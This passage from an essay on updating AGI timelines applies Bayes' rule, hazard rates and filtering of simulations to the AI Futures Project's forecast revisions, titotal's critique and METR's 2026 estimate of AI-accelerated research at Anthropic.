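| Vivid detail | A whistleblower leaks a memo to the press | No |

A story set in 2047 could include the same leak, so the leak favours neither date. Details can still help indirectly. Lifland told AXRP that writing a scenario forces his team to think through what each party would try to do, which may expose a step that can't work. If scenarios with the wrong date usually failed this check, passing it would be some evidence for a scenario's date. But in AI forecasting, a writer can usually fix the faulty step without changing the date.

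The value of an author's judgement depends on how well similar people have forecast AI progress. Todd compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic. This is a reason to take well-informed people who expect AGI early seriously.

But well-informed people disagree with each other. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update found it odd that Kokotajlo and Lifland still gave different dates, and said that if they couldn't persuade each other, studying their work wouldn't change the reader's own view much either. Their work should still change the estimate of someone who expected the full automation of coding in the 2040s, since both men's medians for it were no later than January 2030. But anyone who adopts Kokotajlo's date because he is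 well informed needs a reason not to adopt Lifland's instead.

### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence justifies. It is simplest with odds:

```
new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if AGI arrives by 2030)
                   / P(evidence, if it does not)
```

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the odds to 1.5 to 4, or 27%. A ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 4, or 43%. The reader who jumped from 20% to 50% treated the scenario as evidence with a ratio of 4.

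| Probability before | After a ratio of 1.5 | After a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 14% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% |

To choose a ratio, the reader has to consider both the case where AGI arrives by 2030 and the case where it doesn't. Suppose they think a well-informed forecaster has a 60% chance of predicting AGI by 2030 if it is coming by then, and a 40% chance if it isn't, because enthusiasts often expect things too early. The ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. To get a ratio of 3 with the same 60%, they would have to lower the 40% to 20%, which means believing that well-informed people seldom make that prediction wrongly.

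The ratios for independent pieces of evidence multiply. If an argument, a model and an expert's opinion were independent and each had a ratio of 1.5, together they would give about 3.4 and raise 20% to 46%. The pieces of evidence in a scenario are rarely independent. Lifland and Jurkovic chose many of their model's inputs by judgement, so a reader who counts both the model and their opinion counts much of the evidence twice. One participant in an online debate about the model had never given much weight to its technical side, and had changed their mind only because its authors held these intuitions.

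Kokotajlo faced a similar problem in August 2026. He extrapolated AI's time horizons, AI companies' revenue and AI's effect on programmers' speed, and was struck that all three gave basically the same date for the full automation of coding. But he had guessed the inputs, and Lifland and colleagues admit they may have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. All three trends also reflect the same recent burst of progress. Kokotajlo became only slightly more confident in his forecast, which seems about right.

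### A persuasive story for any date

A skilled writer could probably produce a convincing scenario for AGI in 2028, 2040 or 2075. If so, a convincing scenario for 2028 is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Suppose a reader puts the probability of AGI by 2030 at 20%. They expect a 90% chance of finding a well-written early scenario persuasive if AGI arrives by then, and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Being persuaded has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, which raises their estimate to 22%. Not being persuaded has a ratio of 10/20, which lowers it to 11%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two results average exactly 20%, the estimate before reading. Someone who is sure beforehand that a scenario will raise their estimate should either raise it without reading or discount the effect of reading.

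Authors also choose which facts to include. In his 2007 essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, imagines a clever salesman selling a box that may contain a diamond. The salesman says truthfully that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. The buyer should consider what else the salesman would have mentioned if it were true, because his silence about other signs is also evidence.

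A reader who ignores how a scenario's author selected the evidence can greatly overestimate the chance of early AGI. Suppose there are ten signs of how close AGI is, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 if it points to an early date and 1/1.5 if it points to a late one. A scenario mentions five signs that point to an early date. A reader who multiplies their ratios gets 7.6, enough to raise an estimate from 20% to 65%. But if the author knew all ten signs and mentioned every one that pointed to an early date, the other five must point to a late date. Their ratios cancel the first five, so the estimate should stay at 20%.

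Kokotajlo and colleagues say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, so they are not much like the salesman. Readers can still see a biased selection of scenarios, because gripping ones are more likely to reach them than dull ones.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, written long before he worked on AI 2027, Scott Alexander recalls finding an unorthodox account of ancient history convincing, then finding the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to those. He took the extreme position that when false arguments sound as good to him as true ones, he should ignore how good they sound and keep his previous opinion. His own timeline still reflects some of this caution. In *My AI Opinions*, he prefers Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo's partly because Kokotajlo's seem to require a multi-step argument about computing power that he "can't entirely wrap my head around".

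This caution goes too far if distrust of the people making an argument leads someone to ignore test results that anyone can check. In 2021, Lifland's median estimate for AGI was 2060, partly because he assumed that people who work on AI and AI safety tend to be those who already expect it soon. A year later he moved it to 2050 after badly underestimating AI's progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

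### Why a quick guess should move further

Two people who both say 20% may have good reason to react differently to the same scenario. Someone who made up the number in a minute may never have thought about AI speeding up its own development, while someone who spent months on it has probably already counted that argument and METR's data, and would be mistaken to count them again.

Philosophers call a probability resilient if new evidence is unlikely to change it much. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a coin that nobody has tossed has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that has landed heads in 49 of 98 tosses. If each then lands heads three times in a row, the rule gives 80% for the first coin and 51% for the second.

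A resilient estimate can still be wide. Ord's 80% interval covers about a century, but he has thought about the question for years, so one more scenario gives him little reason to change it.

To revise a whole timeline, a reader can combine two curves on a log scale. Suppose their quick estimate is a lognormal curve with a median wait of 20 years and a log standard deviation, or spread, of 1.2. Going by the scenario alone, they would say 4 years, with a spread of 1.5. If the two estimates rest on independent evidence, each gets a weight proportional to 1 divided by its spread squared:

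```
weight on own estimate = (1/1.2²) / (1/1.2² + 1/1.5²) ≈ 0.61
weight on scenario     = 1 − 0.61 = 0.39
combined median        = e^(0.61 × ln 20 + 0.39 × ln 4) ≈ 10.7 years
combined spread        = 1 / √(1/1.2² + 1/1.5²) ≈ 0.94
```

The scenario nearly halves the median. A reader who already knew most of its contents should give the scenario's curve a larger spread, because they learn less from it. With a spread of 3 instead of 1.5, the combined median would be 16 years.

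Even for the quick guesser, 10.7 years is probably too early, because the two estimates are unlikely to be independent. The reader and the scenario's author have seen the same products and headlines, and if these are misleading, both will be wrong in the same direction. The table shows how the result changes if their errors are correlated.

| Correlation | Weight on scenario | Median (years) | Within 4 years | Over 50 years |
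|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 10.7 | 15% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 12.6 | 16% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 20 | 9% | 22% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the scenario is a noisier version of what the reader already believed and gives them no reason to change their estimate. At 0.5, the chance of AGI within four years is about the same as with independent estimates, but the chance of a wait of more than fifty years is twice as high. Assuming independence therefore causes the most error in the long tail, where reading one scenario would cut the reader's original 22% to 5%.

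This formula is suitable for combining two imperfect measurements of the same thing. A mixture, as with Ada and Ben, is more suitable for someone who thinks that either the scenario or their own estimate is simply wrong. Mixing the two curves with weights of 61% and 39% gives a median of just under 12 years, but a 25% chance that AGI arrives within four years and a 15% chance that it takes more than fifty years.

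### Making room for a possibility nobody had mentioned

Bayes' rule can't introduce a possibility that a reader had never considered, because its probability starts at zero, and zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in a 2013 paper on "reverse Bayesianism". Under their rule, people who become aware of a new possibility reduce the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion, so the odds among the old ones stay the same.

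Suppose a reader had thought of only two futures, one in which AI progress continues steadily and one in which it stalls. After reading AI 2027, they add a third, in which AI speeds up its own development, and give it a 15% probability.

| Future | Before | After | Chance of AGI by 2030 in this future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 60% | 51% | 30% |
| Progress stalls | 40% | 34% | 5% |
| AI speeds up its own development | | 15% | 70% |
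| Overall chance of AGI by 2030 | 20% | 27.5% | |

Steady progress is still one and a half times as likely as a stall. The overall chance changes by about as much as a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would change it. The 15% is still a matter of judgement. The rule also assumes that the new future is separate from the old ones. If the reader had vaguely included faster research under "steady progress", the whole 15% should come from that row, and the overall chance would be 26%.

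Readers can also learn about new obstacles. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at guessing which abilities a task requires, so they discover more gaps each time AI closes the ones on their list. According to the reply, people did once think a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, but with most earlier tests it was clearer that passing them would leave AI far short of AGI. If the critic is even partly right, the table needs another row for obstacles that nobody has identified yet, because a reader who adds only the possibilities in the scenario considers only what its author chose to include.

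### Six steps at 70%

A sceptical reader may make the opposite mistake by splitting the scenario into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Six steps with a 70% chance each give 0.7⁶, or about 12%. This is the chance of that exact path, and the chance of AGI by the scenario's date is higher because AGI could also arrive by other paths.

Suppose that whenever a step fails, there is a 50% chance that something else does the same job. Each step or its substitute then has an 85% chance of happening, and the product rises to 38%. The steps may also have common causes. If the first step has a 70% chance, but each later one has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the product is 41% without substitutes and 66% with them.

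Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In his account, people fail to imagine how different the world would look if the early stages had already happened, so they set the later probabilities too low. They also forget about other routes to the same outcome. And they are reluctant to call any single stage nearly certain, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten stages at 90% each give a combined probability of only 35%. His best-known example is from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump an even chance at each stage, which put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

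The usual reply is that multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, and that anyone could use the label to dismiss any low estimate. A critic has to show which probability is too low or which route is missing. Splitting a story into steps also helps counter the conjunction fallacy, because it makes people notice how much has to go right. And one surprising success for Trump doesn't show that such estimates are usually too low.

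A reader can test for the fallacy by applying the same method to the late date. Suppose they list five conditions for AGI not arriving before 2045, give each a 70% probability, and multiply them to get 17%. Added to the 12% for the early path, that makes only 29%. The other 71% covers futures on neither list, so neither product is a usable estimate of when AGI will arrive. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, told Lifland that however the world turns out, many of the concrete details will have been unlikely beforehand.

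### How far Lifland trusted his own models

In April 2025, Lifland had to decide how much to believe a detailed forecast he had helped write. He and Jurkovic used two models to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding work the best engineers at an AI company do, much faster and more cheaply. One model extended the trend in time horizons, and the other added up the gaps left after AI masters RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied three more forecasters. Every forecaster's final median was later than the models' medians.

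| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Gaps model | Final median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | | 2032 | 2033 |

Lifland explained his choice in the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts. He gave some weight to the possibility that the model rested on confused thinking, used a poor framework or left out important factors. His other approaches to the question mostly pointed to later dates. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* adds that working within a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

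He still moved about 60% of the way from his mid-2024 estimate to the date the models implied. His median for AGI was 2035 in mid-2024, 2032 that December, after early versions of the models gave earlier dates than he expected, and 2031 in April 2025. He allowed one year between a superhuman coder and AGI, so the models implied AGI in 2028 or 2029. Some of the change, however, came from AI doing better on RE-Bench than he had guessed.

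His later adjustments have gone in both directions. In January 2026, his date for the full automation of coding was later than the one from the project's new model, but his date for AGI was about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model made the last stretch before AGI too slow because it left out AI's effects on hardware research and the wider economy. In August, he again pushed his date for coding later to allow for unknown mistakes, but by less than in 2025, because he and his colleagues had tested the new model much more thoroughly, which made its estimates more resilient.

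### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the two models. Among other things, titotal objected to Lifland's 45% probability that each doubling of AI's time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. On that curve, any number of doublings takes less than 45 months in total, so the starting point hardly matters. If AI in 2025 could only do tasks that take humans 15 nanoseconds, instead of 15 minutes, it would need 36 more doublings, but the superhuman coder would arrive only about eight months later. titotal thought the arguments for such a strange curve were very thin.

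titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data. Both matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one had gone to infinity and the other had reached tasks of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never. There were simpler faults too. A graph that the team had publicised didn't come from the model, and the simulation took its date for mastering RE-Bench from the forecasters' judgement, not from the curve they had fitted to the test scores.

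The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts some of this. The team paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and said that it liked the section on the many curves and that the section would have suited its own blog. titotal had found the bug that made the median nine months too early. Together, the corrections moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The team conceded that its reasoning about the accelerating curve was underdeveloped, but after more thought decided that 45% had been too low.

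The deeper disagreement is about whether such models should influence decisions. titotal argued that they first need strong theory or a good match with past data, and advised people to make plans that would survive extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that everyone has to assume something about AGI, even someone who refuses to think about it when deciding whether to go to law school, because law school costs a lot now and pays off over decades. He also pointed out that "extreme uncertainty" could mean spreading the probability evenly over a thousand years or giving some weight to AI company staff who expect AGI soon, and that these lead to very different plans.

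Both are partly right. A flawed model can be better than no model, but a reader who treated the original 55% as a measurement would have been badly misled. Lifland, out of distrust, had already moved his estimate to 2030, almost exactly the year the time-horizon model gave after later corrections. That was partly luck, because corrections can also make a forecast earlier. The team mentions that fixing some key inputs to Tom Davidson's model would move its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027, so Lifland's 2030 estimate may prove too cautious.

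### A procedure for readers

The following steps take an hour or two, most of it spent on the fifth.

1. Before opening the scenario, write down the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of your timeline, your never share, and your reasons. This shows how much thought the estimate contains and prevents you from misremembering it later.
2. After reading, list every argument, fact and expert opinion that was new to you and affects the date. Leave out the plot. If the list is empty, keep your estimate.
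3. Look up the author's own median and range, and read at least one good critic. If the scenario is your only reason to change your mind, you shouldn't end up more confident in an early date than its author is.
4. Choose a likelihood ratio for the whole list, counting items that depend on each other only once. For someone who made a quick guess, 1.5 is a reasonable place to start. A ratio of 3 or more needs a reason that you could explain to a sceptic. Add any new possibilities separately, and don't count the same argument in both places.
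5. Write a slow scenario with as many dates, causes and named actors as the fast one.
6. Revise the estimate, redraw the curve, and check that the late tail hasn't shrunk for no reason.
7. Repeat the estimate a few weeks later without looking at the old one. If it has drifted back, the story was probably doing some of the work.

Most readers will have to write the slow scenario themselves. The AI 2027 team offered prizes for alternatives, but Lifland told AXRP that the entries weren't as exciting as he had hoped. titotal entered one, called "Slopworld", and said that it wasn't a forecast. A bare statement such as "progress slows down" won't do, because it has none of the detail that made the fast story feel real. An outline might look like this:

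| Year | Invented slow scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027 | AI writes almost all the code at the leading companies, but most new ideas have to wait for chips to test them |
| 2029 | A shortage of power delays three large data centres, and investors demand profits |
| 2032 | AI outperforms specialists on any task with a checkable answer, but still can't learn a job over several months as a new employee does |
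| 2037 | A university group finds a way for AI to keep learning safely, and companies spend four years making it affordable |
| 2041 | AI matches skilled humans across most cognitive work |

The reader can then ask what would have to be true for each version to happen, and whether they have seen any evidence of it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for Anthropic's prediction. It defines the prediction precisely enough to test, describes how events up to 2027 would need to unfold for it to be likely, and estimates its probability at about 6%.

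Suppose the reader who began at 20% had chosen a ratio of 1.5 for AI 2027. While writing the slow version, they realise that the scenario's case for faster research depends on solving the shortage of chips for experiments, and that they have no good solution. They lower the ratio to 1.3, which gives 25%. If the slow version had instead required one unlikely obstacle after another, they might have raised the ratio to 2, which gives 33%. In either case, they can say which argument changed their estimate and know what to look up next.

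## Revising the distribution as years pass and evidence arrives

A timeline goes out of date even if its holder reads nothing new. Take the invented forecaster from the first table, whose median at the start of 2027 was 2032. Suppose three years go by without AGI, and the forecaster learns nothing else about AI. The 26% on 2027–2029 now sits on dates that have passed, so the forecaster deletes it. The other 74% has to become 100%, which means dividing every remaining row by 0.74:

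```
P(arrival in a later year, given no AGI yet) = P(arrival in that year) / P(no AGI yet)
```

| | At the start of 2027 | At the start of 2030, without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 2030 | 10% | 13.5% |
| Arrival by the end of 2035 | 66% | 54% |
| Median | 2032 | 2035 |
| 90th percentile | 2051 | 2062 |
| Never | 5% | 6.8% |

This is Bayes' rule applied to simple evidence. Reaching 2030 without AGI rules out the futures in which it arrives by 2029. That evidence was certain in all the other futures, so their odds relative to each other stay the same. The 13.5% is the hazard rate the original table already gave for 2030.

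### Why the date recedes

A year without AGI removes only early dates from the curve, so on its own it can only move the median later. A forecaster who answers "2032" in 2027 and "2035" in 2030 may therefore be using the same original curve, even if a listener suspects them of changing the forecast to avoid being wrong. In this example, the median moves almost two and a half years later over three years, and the wait until the median date shrinks from just under six years to just over five.

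A forecaster who keeps naming the same year as time passes has become more optimistic about the speed of progress. In the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025. Rounding to whole years may hide a small drift, but his median wait fell from about four and a half years to two and a half. Either he had seen evidence of faster progress or he had forgotten to allow for the time that had passed.

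How quickly the date recedes depends on the hazard rate. The next table shows the median further wait, in years, for the four curves with a median of 8 years and a 75th percentile of 16.

| Years already waited | Normal | Exponential | Lognormal | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 8 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 5.6 | 8 | 10.1 | 11.3 |
| 32 | 3.3 | 8 | 14.0 | 19.3 |

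To check the row for 16 years, note that each curve has 25% of its probability left at that point. Half of this is gone when 12.5% remains, at the original 87.5th percentile. That falls at 21.6 years on the normal curve, 24 on the exponential, 26.1 on the lognormal and 27.3 on the log-logistic. Subtracting 16 gives the further wait. (The normal curve starts at 11.8 because the part in the past has already been cut off.)

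On the exponential curve, AGI stays eight years away no matter how much time passes, even if the forecaster has made no mistake. On the last two curves, the wait shrinks a little at first and then grows, because a long failure suggests that the problem is hard. The joke that "AGI is always twenty years away" can accurately describe a forecaster with a constant hazard rate, or one who repeats a comfortable number without thinking about the question. A written curve helps distinguish the two. If the invented forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 falls from 66% to 54% after three uneventful years, time alone explains the drop. A fall to 40% means they have also changed their mind about something, and they should be able to explain what changed.

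The rule also assumes everyone can see that the milestone hasn't been reached. One reader asked the AI Futures Project how it would recognise the full automation of coding, since there might never be a clear moment when companies would rather lose their engineers than their AI. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance it has already happened should leave 10% of the probability on past dates.

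### Moves that nobody can predict

If a quiet year is bound to push the median later, it may seem that the forecaster should save time and push it now. The arithmetic for 2027 shows why not. At the start of that year, the invented forecaster gives AGI a 44% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. There is a 5% chance that it arrives during 2027, which would raise the 44% to 100%. Otherwise, the forecaster deletes the 5% and is left with 39/95, or 41%:

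```
0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 41% = 44%
```

The probability will very likely fall a little, but the small chance of a large rise balances this exactly. An honest forecaster can therefore expect a fall to be more likely than a rise, but must expect the average change to be zero. Medians don't have to balance in this way, so the median of a sound forecast can move later year after year.

As with reading a persuasive scenario, people who already know which way news will move their estimate should revise it without waiting for the news. Several revisions in the same direction are only weak evidence of a mistake. Even if each revision were equally likely to go either way, five in a row would go the same way one time in sixteen.

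### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published revisions to its timelines often enough to show how new evidence changes them. The table lists the project's three milestones separately. All entries are medians except those in the last row.

| Forecast made | Coding fully automated | Superhuman AI Researcher | AI better than top experts at nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
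| April 2025 | Lifland 2030 | | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 |
| July 2025 | | | Lifland 2033 |
| August 2025 | | | Kokotajlo end of 2029 |
| November 2025 | | | Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland 2032 | | Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | | Both about 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | Kokotajlo end of 2028 | |
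| November 2026 | | All authors: probably in 2027 | All authors: 35–65% before 2028 |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable. Lifland's first entry is for the stricter "superhuman coder" milestone. In August 2026, the project decided to assume the fastest feasible progress, which may explain part of that month's change.

The passing of time explains very little of the 2025 shift towards later dates. Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved two and a half years later. If he had given those nine months a 5% chance of bringing AGI, ruling them out once they had passed would have moved his median to the old 52.5th percentile, which was probably less than two months after the old median. The rest of the shift came from evidence and from changes to the project's models.

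Lifland changed his estimate in July 2025 after corrections to the timelines model and signs of "downlift", meaning that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo changed his in August after a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose view he broadly shared. Greenblatt had earlier seen reasonable arguments for progress in 2025 so fast that, by August, AI might succeed half the time at tasks that take a human eight hours. Companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and finished several training runs much larger than the one behind GPT-4, but no very large jump had followed. By November, Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat behind the AI 2027 scenario.

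Most of the remaining delay came from the new model of December 2025. The AI Futures Project said that better modelling had changed its views more than new data had. The new model estimated a smaller speedup to research from AI before coding was fully automated. The result clashed with Kokotajlo's intuition that full automation of coding was at most five years away, but he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. Newspapers reported the resulting later dates in January.

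In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. Newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had kept up the fast trend in time horizons, and METR had released a new version of its measurements that showed faster growth. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his bar for when AI could replace a company's coders. He had thought AI would need to complete tasks that take a human three years, 80% of the time, and he now thought one-year tasks would be enough. Dividing the bar by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new estimate of four months per doubling. Around a third of his total move therefore came from a judgement about what AGI companies need rather than from a measurement of how fast AI was improving.

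They also gave some weight to company researchers who kept predicting early automation. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies had thought it possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so some researchers' belief that it was possible had to be at least some evidence for it.

The August revision was smaller. Lifland and colleagues had added methods based on programmers' speed and AI companies' revenue, and they judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027. Less than three months later, they had to revise nearly everything.

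### What METR measured at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

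The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that this number had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said a true speedup near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

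METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

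The estimate has several weak points. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If the calculation includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Much of the data concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check most of the case.

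A doubling may not sound like much, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it requires a far larger boost to the researchers. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.) The argument has three steps:

- Capabilities depend on both software and training compute. If only software speeds up, it has to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.
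- Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold acceleration takes four to nine times as much labour.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour as time goes on. By now, the boost may have to be around tenfold.

Cotra considers the tenfold figure very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold. Such reports may be too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But if the tenfold figure is even roughly right, AI was already doing much of what the AI Futures Project had expected only later.

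### Keeping the futures that match

Lifland and colleagues published their revision five days after METR's report. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This fits METR's numbers, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, the chance of this speed-up had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

They updated the model by leaving its inputs unchanged and discarding the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate, which were those in which AI research hadn't sped up enough. Forecasters do the same thing when years pass without AGI and they discard the futures in which it has already arrived.

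An invented set of 1,000 simulations shows what such a filter does.

| Kind of future | Simulations | Show the speed-up by November 2026 | Researcher milestone by end of 2027 | After 2040 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 600 | 3 | 2% | 50% |
| Medium | 300 | 12 | 15% | 10% |
| Fast | 100 | 20 | 70% | 1% |
| All, before filtering | 1,000 | 35 | 13% | 33% |
| All, after filtering | 35 | 35 | 45% | 8% |

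Only 3.5% of the simulations pass the filter. Fast futures rise from a tenth of the total to more than half of those that remain. The filter doesn't use arrival dates, and it changes their distribution only because futures with an early speed-up also tend to reach the milestone early.

When Lifland and colleagues kept only the real model's simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. In a typical remaining simulation, AI's "research taste" (its skill in choosing and interpreting experiments) matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most simulations that meet the November condition alone.

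They compared the result with several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, November condition only | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much each further ECI point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
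| Trend in staff reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |

Tom Davidson's toy model also pointed to 2027, if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone. Most of these methods use data from one company and roughly the same period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

One problem with a filter this strict is that a model that gave an event less than a 4% chance may be wrong, and filtering can't correct it. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 10% chance that their model was badly mistaken, and a 20% chance of the speed-up if it was. If the model gave the speed-up a 3.5% chance, seeing the speed-up raises the chance that the model is mistaken from 10% to 39%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's errors but reached no strong conclusions, which is a good reason to rely on other methods as well.

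A subtler problem is that measurement error could have made METR's estimate too high, and the model contained far more futures with a modest speed-up than with a large one. Suppose 25% of simulations have a true speed-up of about 1.3 and 3.5% have one of about 1.7, and that METR is four times as likely to report 1.7 when the true figure is 1.7 as when it is 1.3. The weights are then 25 × 1 = 25 and 3.5 × 4 = 14, so 1.3 is still the more likely of the two. A forecaster who accepts the model's starting probabilities should therefore weight each simulation by how likely METR's findings would be if it were true, instead of keeping only the simulations that match the central estimate. Someone who already distrusted those probabilities, or who finds the staff's reports convincing, has less reason to lower METR's estimate.

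All the authors then revised their forecasts to the November figures in the table of revisions. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. The authors warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

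### What happened to the tail

When a year passes without AGI, the forecaster removes that year's probability and scales up the probability of every later date. Evidence of fast progress instead moves probability from later dates to earlier ones. The November revision had to take probability from later dates to put more than half of it on 2027.

Suppose a forecaster in August gave a milestone an 18% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2070, much like Lifland's curve for coding. If they raise the 18% to 50% and scale down the probabilities of all later dates in proportion, the chance of arrival after 2070 falls to about 6%. Filtering normally cuts the far tail more than this, because it removes slow futures first. In the invented simulations, the share after 2040 fell by three quarters, while the share after 2027 fell only from 87% to 55%.

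Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay that the yearly chance of AGI would drop sharply after 2030. He has also shifted probability toward earlier dates, and now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The distribution still has a tail of later dates, because METR's estimate may be too high, or compute may hold research back later even though it hasn't yet. The revised forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the forecasters call for one. If someone puts the chance of AI outperforming top experts at nearly everything before 2028 at 50% without such a slowdown, but also sees a 20% chance of a pause that would prevent this, their overall estimate should be 40%.

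### Too far, or too late?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the revision went in the right direction but somewhat too far. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year. Mowshowitz reasons that small differences in how fast an exponential process accelerates can shift its dates a lot, and that the measurements are noisy.

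Mowshowitz's sharper complaint is that forecasters should have revised their estimates months earlier. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published four days after METR's report, points out that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. People at the leading companies had also been saying publicly that automated research was close. Mowshowitz had already taken this seriously, so the report changed his view only slightly.

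By the rule about predictable moves, forecasters who could guess what METR would find shouldn't have waited for it. That criticism is only partly fair to the AI Futures Project, because its August forecast came before the Opus 5.5 estimate, and a company's account of its own progress deserves less weight than an outside investigation. Some of the earlier evidence was also private. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on private data when it judged it plausible that models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The project could still have revised its dates in October, when the 1.5 figure was public, and its November revision would then have been smaller.

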